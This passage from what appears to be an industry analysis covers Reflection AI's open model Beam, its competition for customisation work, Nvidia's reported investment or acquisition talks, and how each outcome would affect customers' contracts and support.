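Fireworks AI competes for the customisation work itself. Its customer Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, trained Kimi K3 further and raised the model's score on a demanding test of legal work from 10.8% to 19.7%, at about the same cost per task. Fireworks AI is advertising its own service, but Harvey got something close to what Reflection hopes to sell, without using an American model or hiring the model's developer. Reflection's engineers know Beam better than any outsider, which may be a good reason to hire them, but only for a customer that has already chosen Beam.

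Closed laboratories can afford to spend much more on winning government work, and an agency that uses them doesn't have to customise a weaker model first. Reflection's best chance is with buyers that insist on holding the weights, won't use Chinese models and want the developer's own staff to do the work. Such buyers certainly exist, but there may not be enough of them to pay $2.1 billion a year.

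### The talks with Nvidia

On 10 October, five days after Reflection unveiled Beam, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was in talks to invest more in the company or buy it. The newspaper's sources thought an agreement could come within weeks, though the talks were at an early stage and could still fail. *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Bloomberg separately reported narrower talks about more investment or computing power, with no terms agreed.

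Another option is an acqui-hire, in which Nvidia would hire Reflection's staff and license its technology, but the company would continue to exist. Riley (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly in early talks to buy, acquihire or invest more*, notes that Nvidia had recently used both this method and outright purchase. It licensed the chip company Groq's technology and hired its chief executive in a deal reported at $20 billion, and it agreed to buy Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open models, for $12.9 billion.

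Nvidia has good reasons to want open models to succeed. Institutions that each run their own copy of a model need more chips in total than if they shared a hosted service. Nvidia already benefits from Reflection's spending. Its $800 million investment in Reflection equals a little over five months of the rent Reflection pays SpaceX to use Nvidia chips that SpaceX has bought. Nvidia has also invested in Nebius.

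Reflection would be expensive for Nvidia to buy. Its latest investors would lose money at any price below $27.5 billion, unless their shares carry special protection. That figure is more than twice what Nvidia agreed to pay for Hugging Face, which has far more users. A purchase would also invite a competition review, since Nvidia would own Nemotron, Beam and the site where people download both.

An acqui-hire might avoid that review, but Nvidia can no longer count on that. The New York Times reported in September that the Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured the Groq deal to escape antitrust scrutiny.

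On 12 November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. Chan and Sedensky (2026) report in *Jensen Huang built the company that powers AI* that the company had no succession plan and named its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive. Franzen (2026) asks in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang resigns* how much of America's AI expansion depended on investors' faith in Huang as a dealmaker. An interim chief executive will probably hesitate to spend more than $25 billion on a start-up with no disclosed revenue. A smaller investment, or a supply of chips, would be easier to approve.

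Eight weeks have passed since a deal was supposedly weeks away. Nvidia has backed out of a larger plan before. In September 2025 it signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, but those negotiations had broken down by January, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Halts Plan to Invest $100 Billion in OpenAI, WSJ Says* (2026). Reflection's talks may be continuing quietly, but a customer signing a contract this month should assume that any of the options, or none of them, could still happen.

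### What each outcome would mean for a customer

Beam's released weights stay usable in every case, so the customer's risk lies in what it expects Reflection to do next.

| Outcome | Future models | Support and custom work |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia invests more or supplies chips | Reflection can keep training them | Continue much as before |
| Nvidia hires the staff and licenses the technology | The team's work may go into Nemotron | Depend on who stays at Reflection |
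| Nvidia buys Reflection | Nvidia decides whether Beam continues | Nvidia takes over the contracts and may change what it sells |
| Other investors provide the money | Reflection can keep training them | Continue much as before |
| No deal, and money runs short | Probably stop or become much smaller | Shrink or end |

More investment from Nvidia would be the best of Reflection's three options for most customers. Reflection would have more time to build a business, and customers would keep the supplier they chose. But Reflection might put less effort into running Beam on AMD or Intel chips, which would matter to some of the national laboratories.

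An acqui-hire would be the most awkward outcome for a customer mid-project, because its contract would remain with Reflection while the engineers it relied on might work for Nvidia. The deals differ in how much of the original company remains. Groq kept running its cloud service after its deal, although investors later valued the remaining company at $3.5 billion, less than a fifth of what Nvidia had paid for the licence and staff. Nvidia is paying Poolside $6 billion for its model-building software, investing another $1 billion and offering jobs to 109 employees. Fewer than 115 engineers and researchers had worked on Poolside's model. Poolside's three founders are staying but have not yet explained what the company will do.

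In that deal, the licence money goes to Poolside's investors, so it won't pay for another model. Reflection's investors could profit from a similar deal that left its customers without support.

If Nvidia bought Reflection outright, customers would have a supplier that is very unlikely to run out of money. But Nvidia would have little reason to maintain two similar families of open models for long. A customer with a heavily customised version of Beam might have to redo its training on Nemotron within a year or two to keep up.

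A customer can prepare for these outcomes by paying for engineering in stages and negotiating the right to end the contract and recover any prepayment if Reflection changes owner or loses named staff. It should also keep its own copies of the weights, containers and training recipes, and identify another company that could take over the work.

The trading firm could manage with those precautions, because its own staff or another contractor could keep a retrieval system and a small correction to Beam running. A customer that asked Reflection to operate a whole data centre would have much more trouble, because it would need a new operator almost as soon as Reflection's engineers left, even though the servers would still work.
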